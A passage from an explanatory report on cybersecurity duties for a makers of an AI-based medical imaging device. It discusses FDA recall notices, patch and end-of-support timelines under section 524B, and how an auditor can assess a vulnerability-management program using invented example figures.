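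*FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an attacker could hijack an IntelePACS administrator's session, change or delete study data, and lock out legitimate users. This account comes from a physician's website, not an FDA record.

None of these accounts attributes the problem to a machine-learning part. The GE HealthCare recall concerns a login route, not the deep-learning image reconstruction the company sells for its Revolution scanners. Two of the five still matter to the manufacturer of the invented device, because Centricity and IntelePACS handle the kind of images the device's model reads. An intruder who changed X-rays in IntelePACS could carry out false data injection without touching the device. The manufacturer should therefore ask which of its 400 hospitals use either product.

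The FDA published most of its records late, as it did with the ZOLL defibrillator. It published the Impella notice nine days after the manufacturer told customers, but took 43 to 90 days to publish the Edan and GE HealthCare records in the table.

### Released patches and unsupported versions

Like section 524B, the FDA's 60-day condition concerns distributing a fix, not installing it. A hospital may need to schedule downtime, test the update with its PACS or wait for a service engineer. It may not know which machines need the update. In November 2026, hospital staff were still searching their networks and medical devices for a serious Java flaw after Oracle had released fixes, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026).

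If a hospital restores the server from an old backup after installing a patch, it may bring back the vulnerable version, so the manufacturer has to keep confirming which version is running. The FDA expects manufacturers to follow up with users after the first 60 days where necessary.

When a manufacturer ends support for a version of its device, flaws found later stay open on the servers that still run it. Suppose support for version 1.0 ends on 30 June 2027, while 60 hospitals still run it. Their servers are as secure on 1 July as the day before, but the manufacturer will not patch the next flaw in Linux or PyTorch. Each hospital then has to upgrade, isolate the server as far as possible, or stop using the device. The manufacturer can make this easier by announcing the date years ahead, offering an upgrade that runs on the same server, and providing a final SBOM and a list of open flaws.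 It should also end support no later than support ends for the underlying Linux system, unless it has arranged another source of patches.

Changing the old version legally may also be hard. Morgan Lewis points out that section 524B makes no exception for outdated devices that nobody can patch, and that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not explain how such devices could comply. If changing one requires a new submission, the manufacturer may have to redesign the device first.

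### Judging the program from outside

An auditor can judge much of this work from a few dates and counts. Suppose an auditor visits the maker of the invented device in April 2027 and finds these four flaws in the vulnerability record (all the figures are invented):

| Flaw in | Days from publication to record | Days from record to released fix | Hospitals affected | Updated within 90 days of release |
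|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 1 | 21 | 400 | 352 (88%) |
| Unpix | 1 | 59 | 260 | 221 (85%) |
| Image-resizing library | 3 | 40 | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| Login page library | 95 | 34 | 140 | 126 (90%) |

The manufacturer released every fix within 60 days of learning of the flaw, and the median time to detection is two days, but neither figure shows that the login page flaw was public for 129 days before hospitals could get a fix. That is well beyond VulnCheck's median of 80 days from publication to exploitation. The auditor should therefore ask for the longest times as well as the medians, and for the cause of each long delay. The login page fix was late because the CVE entry had no product name, and the manufacturer learned of the flaw only when a hospital asked about it.

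The reported share of hospitals that have installed a fix depends on how the manufacturer counts those that don't reply. For the Unpix flaw, 221 hospitals confirmed installation, 14 said they had not installed the fix, and 25 never replied. Leaving out the 25 gives 94% (221 of 235), but an auditor should count them as not updated, which gives 85% (221 of 260).

The auditor can look for flaws the manufacturer missed by picking a known past CVE, without warning the analyst, and checking whether the manufacturer recorded it, when, and what it decided. The PyTorch flaw from April 2025 would suit the invented device. If the CVE affects a component that the device doesn't contain, the analyst can run the search on the test SBOM.

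Repeating a search later can make the process look better than it was, because databases improve over time. A CVE that had no product name when it was published may have one now, so a scanner may find it today even though the original scan missed it. The auditor should check the logs from the time or choose a CVE that still has no product name. The test should also include an advisory about an X-ray machine and a paper on attacks against chest X-ray models, since a package search would find neither.

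Suppose the auditor tries 20 past findings and the process catches 17. The success rate is 85%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%. The three misses are more useful than the percentage. If all three concern peripherals, the manufacturer probably needs better contact with hospitals and equipment makers rather than a faster scanner.
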